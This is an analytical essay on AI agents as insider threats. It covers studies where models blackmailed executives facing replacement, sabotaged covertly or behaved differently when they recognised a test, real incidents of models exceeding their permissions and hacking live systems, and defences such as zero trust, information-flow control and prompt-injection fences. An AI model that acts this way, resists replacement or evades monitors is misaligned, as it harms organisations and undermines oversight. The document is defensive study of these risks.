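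Shenk is right about the rates, and the researchers largely agree with him. In 2025, Anthropic deliberately closed off the harmless options and put the affair and the planned replacement close together in a small set of emails, which may have invited the model to use everything it found. In 2026, Lynch and colleagues again deliberately searched for failures. They developed the research scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low score may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario in which it would fail. This doesn't fully explain Gemini's secrecy, because Opus 4.5 was a target of the same search and always disclosed its interventions.

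The objection has less force for a security engineer, who has to plan for people who stage scenarios. The email that set off the espionage in 2025 came from somebody who claimed to represent a rival company, and the models had no evidence that it was genuine. Anyone who can email an agent can try the same thing and keep rewriting the message until it works.

### Does the agent know that it is a test?

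Staged tests could also understate the risk if models behave better when they recognize a test. The American guards at Y-12 scored "outstanding" in mock attacks because they knew the plans in advance, so their scores were weak evidence of how they would respond to a real attack.

Anthropic examined this in 2025 by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model stated that it was in a test 64.8% of the time and in a real deployment 21.4% of the time. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs it called a test and 55.1% of those it called real.

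The gap is suggestive, but what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The researchers also didn't assign the belief at random, so something about a particular run could have made the model more likely both to call the situation real and to blackmail.

Lynch and colleagues report a later experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to recognizing a test. The model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Some of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from models recognizing a famous test. But 7% is still far below Claude Opus 4's 96%, so better training probably explains most of the improvement.

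In 12 of 20 runs of the research-project scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation, more often than any other model. It also sabotaged covertly more often than any other model, in 7 of those 12 runs and 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether suspecting a test made covert sabotage more or less likely, and a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

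### Rule-breaking on real systems

The reports from real systems show a different kind of misconduct from the simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data restricted by a fee or an access token, or got around the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

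Most of these cases were forms of what the company calls persistence, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model could not finish its task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Employees similarly break rules for convenience, the most common motive in Verizon's count of deliberate misuse. Neither behavior requires disloyalty, so an organization that looks only for people with a grudge or a financial motive would miss both.

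The case that drew the most attention is hard to classify. In July 2026 a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes.

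In the terms of Bishop and colleagues, the ideal policy surely forbade false reports to the police, but the written policy did not. If the model broke no rule it had been given, the false report was an error and not a defection, though the police had reason not to care about the difference. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the department learned of it only when Anthropic got in touch in October, more than eleven weeks later.

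Anthropic used both approaches that people have tried with human insiders. It began changing its training to make the models less inclined to behave this way, and it removed the opportunity by switching off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The more serious incidents happened in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that four Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during such tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported when the first cases became public in July.

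Anthropic at first regarded these as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated, but it changed its mind after closer study. Claude Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7's behavior was closer to an honest mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and it attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack.

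The developer had full access to the models' written reasoning and still took more than a month to move these cases from one category to the other. An ordinary customer would have much less information. The incidents also make test awareness harder to interpret, because here the stated belief that nothing was real went along with worse behaviour. A model that behaves well when it thinks it is being observed may still behave recklessly when it thinks nobody can get hurt.

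Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise but were still not safe. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In the real incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise.

### How often does it happen?

The known rates of misbehaviour in routine use are very low. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring showed the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and behaving in a clearly dishonest way in fewer than 0.0002%. Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more incidents like those in the hacking exercises and found none as severe.

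The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had deliberately left the internet connected, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

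These figures cover different models and different kinds of misconduct, so ratios between them would mean little, but they fit the description of a semi-cooperative party. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses a similar description in a heading, "limited context-dependent misalignment".

A low rate can also produce many cases. If an organization's agents generate a million responses a day and circumvent a restriction in 0.01% of them, that is a hundred cases a day. The true rate may be higher than the detected rate, because monitoring can miss cases.

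### What differs from a human insider

Copies of one model are more likely to defect together than employees with the same job, because the copies share nearly everything. Employees differ in their debts, consciences and home lives, so something that turns one of them will leave most of the others unmoved. Engineers call it correlated defection when several parties defect together because they share a cause, a design or an agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned against the research project in 19 runs out of 20. In one of the hacking exercises, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real target without any contact between them. Agents can also coordinate, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

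The sameness of the copies helps the defender. A company can test one copy before giving another any access, and a correction in training can reach every later copy at once, neither of which is possible with human staff.

Agents can also act faster than human insiders, who often take months or years to move from a grievance to an act, which gives colleagues time to notice. In the simulations, the agents went from objection to sabotage within a single session. Agents also produce more work than people can supervise by reading. To search its 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first used an automatic filter and then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

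An employee who considers stealing risks losing a salary and a reputation, and possibly going to prison. An AI agent has no career to lose, though its developer can withdraw or retrain it. In the 2025 simulations, however, the prospect of replacement was one of the things that provoked misconduct. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when it was threatened with replacement, even without any conflict over goals. Dismissal can provoke people too, as the records of computer sabotage show, but most people also fear it beforehand and behave accordingly, and nobody has shown that models do the same.

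Outsiders can manipulate employees and agents by some of the same methods. An attacker gets only a few attempts to deceive a particular clerk before the clerk becomes suspicious, but may be able to practise on an agent by renting the same model and trying thousands of messages in private. A model's output can also mislead another model. Mythos 5's written insistence that it was in a simulation misled one of Anthropic's own monitoring systems, which would have missed the incident as a result.

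### A new kind of insider?

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that governments should treat AI agents as insiders. It says that a model on a classified network has authorized access and could do harm with it, intentionally or not. American defence agencies already run models on such networks, but several of the rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so existing programmes may not cover models.

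Apollo Research recommends testing agents in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and adding controls that hold even if an agent gets past the tests and the monitoring. It concedes that misconduct in a controlled test does not necessarily predict misconduct in use.

Its case for closing the gap is strong and doesn't depend on the disputed rates, because an agent that only makes mistakes with secret files is an insider risk too. The memorandum also calls the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. That is true of the damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whoever sent it, but less true of the remedies. Background checks look for debts, foreign ties and a history of breaking rules, and they assess each person separately. For an agent, the relevant history is the model's, so a bad finding applies to every copy in use.

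The word "insider" also covers only half of the problem. When Claude Code read a hidden instruction in a code file and sent secret keys to an attacker, it used an insider's access to carry out an outsider's intention. An agent that reads email, web pages and documents regularly takes in text from strangers, and any of it may contain instructions. Vetting the model before deployment can't establish how it will respond to a message written later.

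## What does zero trust architecture still assume about an approved user?

Vetting happens before a party gets access, but the party can turn against the organization at any time afterwards. The organization can respond by checking each request when it arrives, wherever it comes from. The best-known version of this approach is zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out its principles.

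The name "zero trust" is somewhat misleading. The architecture removes the trust a request used to get from its network location, but the people and programs whose requests it approves can still do harm with what they receive.

### No trust from location

Organizations traditionally put a firewall around their network and gave anyone who logged in behind it access to many systems. An intruder who got past the firewall could then move from machine to machine, which engineers call lateral movement. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicized the weakness of relying on a single outer defence. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

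In a zero trust design, a request from a desk at headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from a café. The organization grants access to one resource for one session, which doesn't entitle the user to any other resource. It also follows least privilege, so someone who only needs to read a file can't delete it. The system keeps checking during the session, and if it detects a sign of trouble, such as unusual activity, it can require the user to log in again or close the connection.

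Rose and colleagues compare an implicit trust zone to an airport boarding area. Everyone there has passed the security checkpoint, and the airport treats them all as safe while they walk around. Zero trust makes the zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever it protects. But some zone always remains beyond the checkpoint, and the checkpoint cannot control what happens there.

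*Zero Trust Architecture* defines zero trust with reference to "a network viewed as compromised". The classic internet threat model already assumes a hostile network, and this definition extends that assumption to the organization's own cables and offices, but not to the approved user.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee in human resources wants to open the personnel database from a company laptop. Three components handle the request. The policy engine decides whether to allow it. The policy administrator carries out that decision by opening or closing the connection. The policy enforcement point stands between the employee and the database and passes only the traffic that the administrator has authorized. In one common arrangement, the request goes through five steps:

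1. Software on the laptop picks up the request and forwards it to the policy administrator.
2. The administrator passes it to the policy engine, which evaluates it and logs the decision.
3. If the engine approves, the administrator sets up a channel between the laptop's software and a gateway directly in front of the database. This may involve sending them a network address and a session key.
4. The laptop and the gateway connect, and encrypted data starts to flow.
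5. The administrator closes the channel when the work is finished, when the session times out or when the employee fails to log in again.

The database communicates only with its gateway, so the employee has no other route to it. The policy components exchange messages over a separate control network that ordinary machines can't reach directly.

The enforcement point in this arrangement has two parts, the software on the laptop and the gateway. An employee who turns against her employer has the laptop, so only the gateway is clearly outside her influence. The policy engine also uses information about the laptop that a skilled employee might be able to falsify, such as which software it runs.

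### How the trust algorithm decides

The policy engine makes its decision using a procedure that Rose and colleagues call the trust algorithm. The algorithm combines the request, the state of the device, the minimum requirements for the resource, reports of current attacks and what the organization knows about the user. Organizations can build it in several ways, and the choice affects what an insider can do without being caught.

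A criteria-based algorithm lists conditions for each resource and allows only requests that meet all of them. A score-based algorithm adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a correct password and login code earn 40 points, a fully updated company laptop earns 30 and a familiar location earns 20. If the database requires more than 60, an employee who logs in from a hotel on her updated company laptop scores 70 and gets in, although a criteria-based algorithm that required all three would refuse her. If the score is low, the engine can also grant less than the user asked for, such as permission to read a file but not to change it.

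Suppose the employee is at her usual desk and plans to sell the records. She scores the full 90 points and meets every criterion, because none of the evidence concerns why she wants the records. The hospital's access controls had the same problem with Yasmin, whose account could read medical records for any purpose.

The other choice is whether to consider the user's history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request alone, which is faster but can miss an attack in which every request falls within the user's role. A contextual algorithm compares each request with the user's recent behaviour. If a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, a contextual algorithm may send an alert when the number suddenly passes 100.

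Rose and colleagues consider contextual algorithms the ideal, although some organizations lack the infrastructure for them. They also write that these algorithms can help against an attacker who stays close to normal behaviour, but their examples don't support this very well. Each involves a visible change of habit, such as an accountant logging in to the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognizable location.

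An employee who needs 20 records a day for her work could open another ten for herself without exceeding her normal range. Over 250 working days, she would collect 2,500 extra records. A lower alert threshold might catch her, but it would also produce more false alarms when colleagues are busy.

### What happens when an approved employee turns

Whatever this employee's reason for turning against the organization, zero trust stops her from using her account to reach the payment system or any other resource outside her permissions. This guarantee holds if every route to those resources passes through an enforcement point, the policy components work correctly and the permissions are right. On an old network with a firewall around it, she might have been able to explore much of the organization.

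Her permissions do cover the personnel database, though, and Rose and colleagues use almost the same case to show the limit of the design. An attacker or compromised employee who has a valid human resources employee's login and company device "may still be able to access an employee database". Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, makes a stolen password less useful, but it does not stop a real employee from misusing her own access.

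The guarantee also applies to accounts and devices, not people. If the employee gets hold of a payroll clerk's login and laptop, she has the clerk's permissions as well as her own. The password alone shouldn't be enough, because a zero trust system authenticates the device separately.

By closing off other routes, zero trust also changes whom attackers target. When an intruder could start from any machine on the network, nearly any employee could provide a way in. Under zero trust, someone who wants the personnel records needs an account that can read them, and Rose and colleagues expect such accounts to become the primary targets. The few people who hold them are easier to protect than a larger group, but they therefore face more attempts to trick, bribe or threaten them, and bribes and threats can turn insiders against their organization.

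### What the organization still has to trust

In the security sense, the human resources employee is trusted with the personnel database, and the policy engine and policy administrator are trusted with every resource, because no two resources can communicate without their approval.

Zero trust architecture trusts the people who configure these components to the same degree. An administrator who can edit the engine's rules may be able to make unapproved changes, such as adding the payment system to a friend's permissions, and the engine would enforce the new rule like any other. Rose and colleagues recommend logging every configuration change and making it subject to audit. This can expose the administrator afterwards and may discourage the attempt, but it doesn't block the change. The tool that holds the access rules needs protection even from people who can only read it, because the rules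 show an attacker which accounts are worth compromising.

The permissions themselves also have to be accurate. Rose and colleagues advise organizations to assign privileges individually and not just by role, since a role tends to include privileges that some of its members never need. They also expect administrators to spend a period after installation correcting misconfigured rules that block legitimate work. This process probably makes permissions too generous over time, because employees who can't open a file they need will complain quickly, but few people report having access they don't need.

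Contextual algorithms also depend on the user's behavioural history. The user produces that history, so one who has cooperated for years has also supplied the baseline for detecting changes in their behaviour. If Robert Hanssen had regularly searched the FBI's database for his own name from the start, a system that looked for such changes would have classed those searches as normal for him.

A patient insider can also gradually raise the baseline the system compares her against. Suppose the system raises an alert when someone opens more than about three times as many records as in the previous month. An employee who starts at 30 a day and adds 10% each month will pass 100 after 13 months without coming close to an alert. A fixed limit of 100 would catch her then, because it doesn't depend on her earlier activity. But somebody has to choose that limit, and it may be wrong for a colleague with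 a different job.

### Software agents as administrators

In 2020 Rose and colleagues warned about artificial intelligence and other software agents that help to run a zero trust system, sometimes in place of a human administrator. An attacker might induce or coerce such an agent into doing something the attacker has no permission to do, which is the confused deputy problem again. An agent may also face weaker authentication requirements than a person, such as a single software key where a human administrator would need two proofs of identity. An attacker who stole the key could impersonate the agent.

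The warning covers agents that deal with the policy engine, where deception does the most damage. An ordinary agent that follows a hidden instruction can misuse only its own permissions, but one that manages access rules could change everyone's. How such agents should prove their identity was still an open question in 2020.

NIST's main follow-up addressed the more practical question of whether organizations could build these systems at all. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems that NIST and 24 collaborators, including Microsoft, Cisco and Google Cloud, built from commercially available technology. These working examples are valuable because the lack of standard connections between different companies' products was one of the recognized obstacles in 2020. But the new systems follow the 2020 principles, so an approved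 employee who turns against her employer can still misuse whatever they let her open.

### Giving agents their own identity

NIST now runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports shared technical protocols for agents and research on their security and identity. As part of it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how existing standards should apply to agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

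One of their questions was how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A manager can list a payroll clerk's tasks and grant access to match. An agent told to find out why staff costs rose last quarter may need files that nobody thought of. If its permissions are too narrow, it will stop, ask for help or look for a way round the restriction, as Anthropic's models did on real websites. Permissions that are too broad give the agent extra access that it can use if it defects.

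NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on the responses, reports that many people in organizations let an agent log in as them. The agent then has all of their permissions, and the log attributes its actions to them. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. An investigator could then tell the agent's actions from the person's.

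Giving an agent its own identity makes its actions traceable but doesn't make them safe. US guidance on agents, as summarized by Enterprise Security Tech, warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in the audit logs. The logs would correctly record which agent acted and that it had permission.

Another common shortcut is to give an agent a key that works for months and gives access to a whole service. Many such keys are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use, and developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Remedies include tokens that expire quickly, cover a narrow task and work only for the agent that received them. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The guidelines address theft, but an agent can also misuse a token it was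 legitimately given.

Even the guarantee against lateral movement is weaker for agents than it looks. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may gain further access by exploiting a flaw or finding "orphaned credentials", working keys that nobody manages any more. The architecture already covers this in theory, since a well-run organization has no such keys, but an agent that searches thousands of files to finish a task is much more likely than an employee to come across one forgotten in an old file.

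Two incidents from 2026 show the difference between escaping permissions and misusing them. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, collected credentials and moved laterally across the company's internal systems. Zero trust is meant to contain this kind of attack.

The other incident happened in a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. Bhushan stresses that the agents could already do more than they were meant to, so they didn't have to escape from anything. Checking every request against the agents' permissions would not have helped unless somebody had first narrowed those permissions.

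An organization could instead ask a person to approve each sensitive step. NIST considers this risky as a main defence, because people who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. Some developers are therefore testing "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. This reduces interruptions, but the person still has to notice anything harmful in the plan.

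NIST's project on agent identity is also deliberately limited in scope. Booth and colleagues start with agents that an organization runs itself and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. A company that follows the resulting guidance may control its own purchasing agent well and still know very little about the supplier's agent negotiating with it.

### Permissions as policy

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields through interviews and a workshop. Permission frameworks for AI agents ranked third among the most important areas for work, behind a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of incident information. Such a framework would let an organization manage and audit an agent's interactions with the outside world through detailed permissions that follow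 a written policy.

The ranking summarizes expert opinion and is not evidence that these frameworks work. Some of the people who wrote the agenda also have a commercial interest in it. Everett Smith, for example, co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for overseeing agents, and the recommendation could expand the market for those tools, according to the agenda's disclosure statement. Independent reviewers checked the agenda for this kind of influence. The participants ranked at least six other areas above permission frameworks on cost-effectiveness.

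There is still a good case for the frameworks. A policy engine can enforce only the permissions it has, and for many agents nobody has carefully decided what those should be. Better identities and tokens don't fix this weakness, but the frameworks address it. In Bishop and colleagues' terms, a framework would bring the configured policy closer to the ideal one.

An agent that answers employees' questions about their pay might have broad permission to read the personnel database at any time. A narrower rule could let it read an employee's record only while that employee has a question open. Then, if the agent turned against the company or followed an outsider's hidden instruction, it could expose only the records of the employees it was helping at the time. This limit works only if the agent can't influence when the rule grants access. If it can open a question in an employee's name, it can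 give itself access to any record.

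## Which guarantees hold whatever the agent decides?

If an agent can influence a limit, as the pay agent might, the limit holds only while the agent cooperates. If every request is checked by a separate component that the agent can't bypass or alter, the limit holds equally well whether the agent is a thief, a tired clerk or a model following a stranger's instructions.

Safeguards that hold whatever the agent decides give a designer the firmest guarantees against a party that usually cooperates but might not. They protect against less harm than people often expect, though, and some block a lot of useful work.

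### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It usually cleared every user for the most secret file on the machine. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) pointed out that this eliminated the threat from inside only "by definition". Once uncleared people could write and run programs on the same machine, one of them could attack the operating system. Operating systems of the time had 100,000 instructions or more, and most of that code ran with unrestricted access to memory. A mistake almost anywhere in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine, and there was too much code for anyone to check it all.

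Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the program's user is allowed that kind of access. Permission to read a file, for example, doesn't include permission to change it.

The monitor has to meet three conditions. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can edit the monitor can edit its own limits. It must always be invoked, even for requests from the operating system, because a single unchecked route to a file lets a program bypass the checks on the others. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can be sure that it works.

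If all three hold, engineers don't need to worry about how the other programs are written, only about what they have permission to do. Anderson called the mechanism a device for the "containment of programs in execution" and said it was not a complete model of secure computing. Somebody still has to set the permissions. The same is true of the enforcement point in a zero trust network, which plays the same role.

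Saltzer and Schroeder included two of these conditions among their eight design principles of 1975, as "complete mediation" and "economy of mechanism". To limit the harm from mistakes, they also included "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should list what it permits and refuse everything else. If an administrator forgets an entry on that list, a legitimate request fails and somebody complains, whereas a missing entry on a list of forbidden actions lets a harmful request through, and probably nobody notices.

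Practitioners have adopted these principles unevenly. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) observed that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A reference monitor guarantees very little without simplicity and complete mediation.

### The confused deputy

A monitor needs a record of who may do what. This can be a list kept with each file, naming the principals who may use it, or a set of capabilities given to each principal. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object it names.

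The choice can decide whether an honest program does harm. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept a statistics file, so the administrators had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held Tymshare's billing records.

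One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

Nobody had tampered with the compiler, and its code did what the programmers intended. They considered making it refuse file names in its own directory, but some users might have good reason to write there. They could have made it refuse just the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare then added a command that let a program "switch hats" by stating whose authority it was using. But some programs needed to choose among more than two authorities, and the system had other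 kinds of permission besides access to files.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Capabilities remove the problem. The compiler holds a ticket for its statistics file, and the user gives it a ticket for the file that will receive the notes. A user with no right to change the billing records has no ticket for them, so the compiler can't damage them on that user's behalf.

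### Prompt injection

An AI agent that reads email is in much the same position as the compiler. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent obeys, a stranger has used the user's authority. This attack is called prompt injection. It can work even on an entirely cooperative agent, because the agent is following instructions that came from the wrong person.

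Capabilities help less with language models than they did at Tymshare. The compiler's code kept its two jobs apart, and only the operating system failed to distinguish them. A language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate them. An agent with the capability to send email may therefore use it on behalf of whoever writes the most persuasive text.

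Developers can mark untrusted text and ask the model not to follow any instructions in it, a technique called spotlighting. This works only to the extent that the model complies. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting, by adapting their attacks to each one.

### Keeping a stranger's text away from the decisions

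A designer can instead build the separation outside the model. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025. In Dongol's description of this kind of agent, a trusted planner reads the user's request and decides which tools the task needs before the agent reads anything untrusted. A separate, quarantined model then reads the emails or web pages and returns only values in a fixed format, such as a date. A hostile email can therefore make the date wrong, but it can't add a step to the plan.

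FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner adjust its plan as it goes. It puts two labels on every piece of data, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, so a paragraph that draws on a trusted request and an untrusted email is untrusted. Fixed rules check each action the agent proposes against these labels, and the model cannot override the result. This approach is called information-flow control.

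Suppose the user wants the agent to forward three emails to a colleague. If the planning model reads the emails, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the rules stop it from sending anything. FIDES therefore stores the emails in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can then tell the system to send the variable's contents to the colleague, and no stranger's text has influenced that instruction. If the user wants a summary, a quarantined model with no tools writes it to another variable. A hostile email could still make the summary useless, for example by including an instruction to leave it blank, but it couldn't change the recipient.

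Some tasks are harder because the next step depends on what is in the emails. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request, the planner has to find out whether the emails contain a request. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, which is too short to carry an instruction. A stranger could still get an unwanted meeting onto the calendar by emailing a request.

### What the separation costs

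Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace, and 36 attacker goals. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o, with no checks, carried out 152 injected attacks. FIDES carried out 21 with its checks off and none with them on. The ordinary agent also carried out none when the researchers gave it the same kind of checks. The checks therefore provide the security, while the variables and quarantined model let the agent do some of the work that the checks would otherwise block.

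The table shows the percentage of tasks each design completed when nobody was attacking. The last column is a simple average of the other four.

| Design (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 61 |
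| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |

Full protection cut the completion rate from 84% to 50%. Some of that loss came from the model rather than the design, because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls that tainted its own context. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably lose less.

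However, a better model won't remove the refusals that the rules are designed to produce. In about 44% of the banking tasks, the agent must read something before it knows what to do, and many of these tasks require it to read a file and follow the instructions inside. A prompt injection also works by getting the agent to follow instructions in text it reads. The rules can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one when both arrive as untrusted text, so somebody has to vouch for the file or the agent has to stop.

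The count of zero successful attacks covers only the attacks in this benchmark, and it excludes cases in which an attacker distorted some text without changing what the agent did.

FIDES leaves a bigger gap for a semi-cooperative agent, because it protects against other people's instructions and its threat model trusts the language model itself. If the planning model itself decided to make a harmful payment, the check on trust would let the payment through, because no untrusted text had influenced the decision. The check on who may read the data should still help, because it compares the data with the recipient regardless of why the model sends it. Dongol's proofs also assume a trusted planner.

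### Where to put the fence

To work out which defences stop an injected instruction from leaking data, Dongol used software that checks mathematical proofs. Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary version that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if injection lets attackers learn nothing that they couldn't also learn from the imaginary one. For example, if an assistant already sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that extracts the calendar doesn't count as a leak, but one that also extracts a password reset code does.

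The main theorem concerns a "fence", a rule in the monitor that takes tools away. If the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could use, no later than when the agent first sees untrusted content, then the agent is secure whatever its plan. This holds even if the model misreads any text as an instruction and uses any secret in its memory. The proof assumes that each injection triggers only one call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their timing.

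Raising the fence after the agent reads an email can be too late, even if the agent has not yet opened a secret file. The agent's memory may already contain private data from earlier work, and an injected call can send that data out before the fence goes up.

The same analysis shows how a human approval can fail. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then lets the agent's next message through, whatever it says. An injected instruction can make the agent use up that approval by sending private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply Alice wanted. If her approval covers the exact text, the injected call can send only that text. Approving "send an email" therefore limits the agent much less than approving a particular email.

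A fence can stop an agent from doing useful work, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't answer it. The security proof doesn't account for this loss. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses everything trivially meets the security guarantee, so designers have to measure usefulness separately.

### A loss with a ceiling

Some limits don't require anyone to know where an instruction came from. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers through a payment service that the agent can't alter. The service allows at most 20 payments a day, of at most $500 each, to payees on a list that a person maintains. The company can revoke the agent's access within two days of the first bad payment. The most it can lose in payments is

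20 payments × $500 × 2 days = $20,000.

This ceiling is the same whether the agent makes random errors, obeys a stranger or has waited a year for a chance to defect. An agent that plans to defect on a $10,000 payment can never make that payment. Restricting payments to approved suppliers doesn't lower the ceiling, but it means that a thief needs an accomplice among them.

Each number in this calculation depends on details that are easy to get wrong. For example, "a day" has to mean any period of 24 hours. If the counter resets at midnight instead, an agent with access from 11 p.m. on Monday to 11 p.m. on Wednesday can make 20 payments on each of the three days, for a total of 60 payments and $30,000.

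The limit must also apply to the company's account as a whole, because 50 copies of the agent with separate allowances could lose $1 million between them. The service has to process requests one at a time, or two that arrive together could both be approved as the twentieth. Revoking access has to cancel payments already in the queue.

The two days are the weakest part of this guarantee. If the company takes 30 days to notice the first bad payment and another two to act, the ceiling is $320,000. The payment service by itself guarantees only a limit of $10,000 a day, and the total depends on how soon somebody notices. The company could make access expire every two days unless a person reviews the payments and renews it. Then a forgotten review would stop the payments, although a reviewer who misses a false invoice would still renew the access.

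### A monitor cannot make an agent do good work

An agent could also spend its whole allowance on bills that aren't due and leave the urgent ones unpaid. The company would lose less than $20,000 in payments, but it might also lose a supplier. No limit on payments prevents this, for a mathematical reason.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules saying that some bad thing never happens. A monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, so the rule must be broken at a definite moment. For example, a monitor can enforce "Never pay more than $500" by halting the agent just before it exceeds the limit. But it can't enforce "Pay every genuine invoice eventually",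 because however long the agent has delayed, it may still pay later.

Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service. But the seller can still do nothing, and halting an idle seller doesn't help the customer.

With a deadline, the rule is broken at a definite time, but the monitor still can't enforce it by halting the agent, because the deadline will pass anyway. A more powerful monitor can take actions of its own, so it could pay an overdue invoice itself. It would then be doing the agent's job and would need to judge which invoices are genuine.

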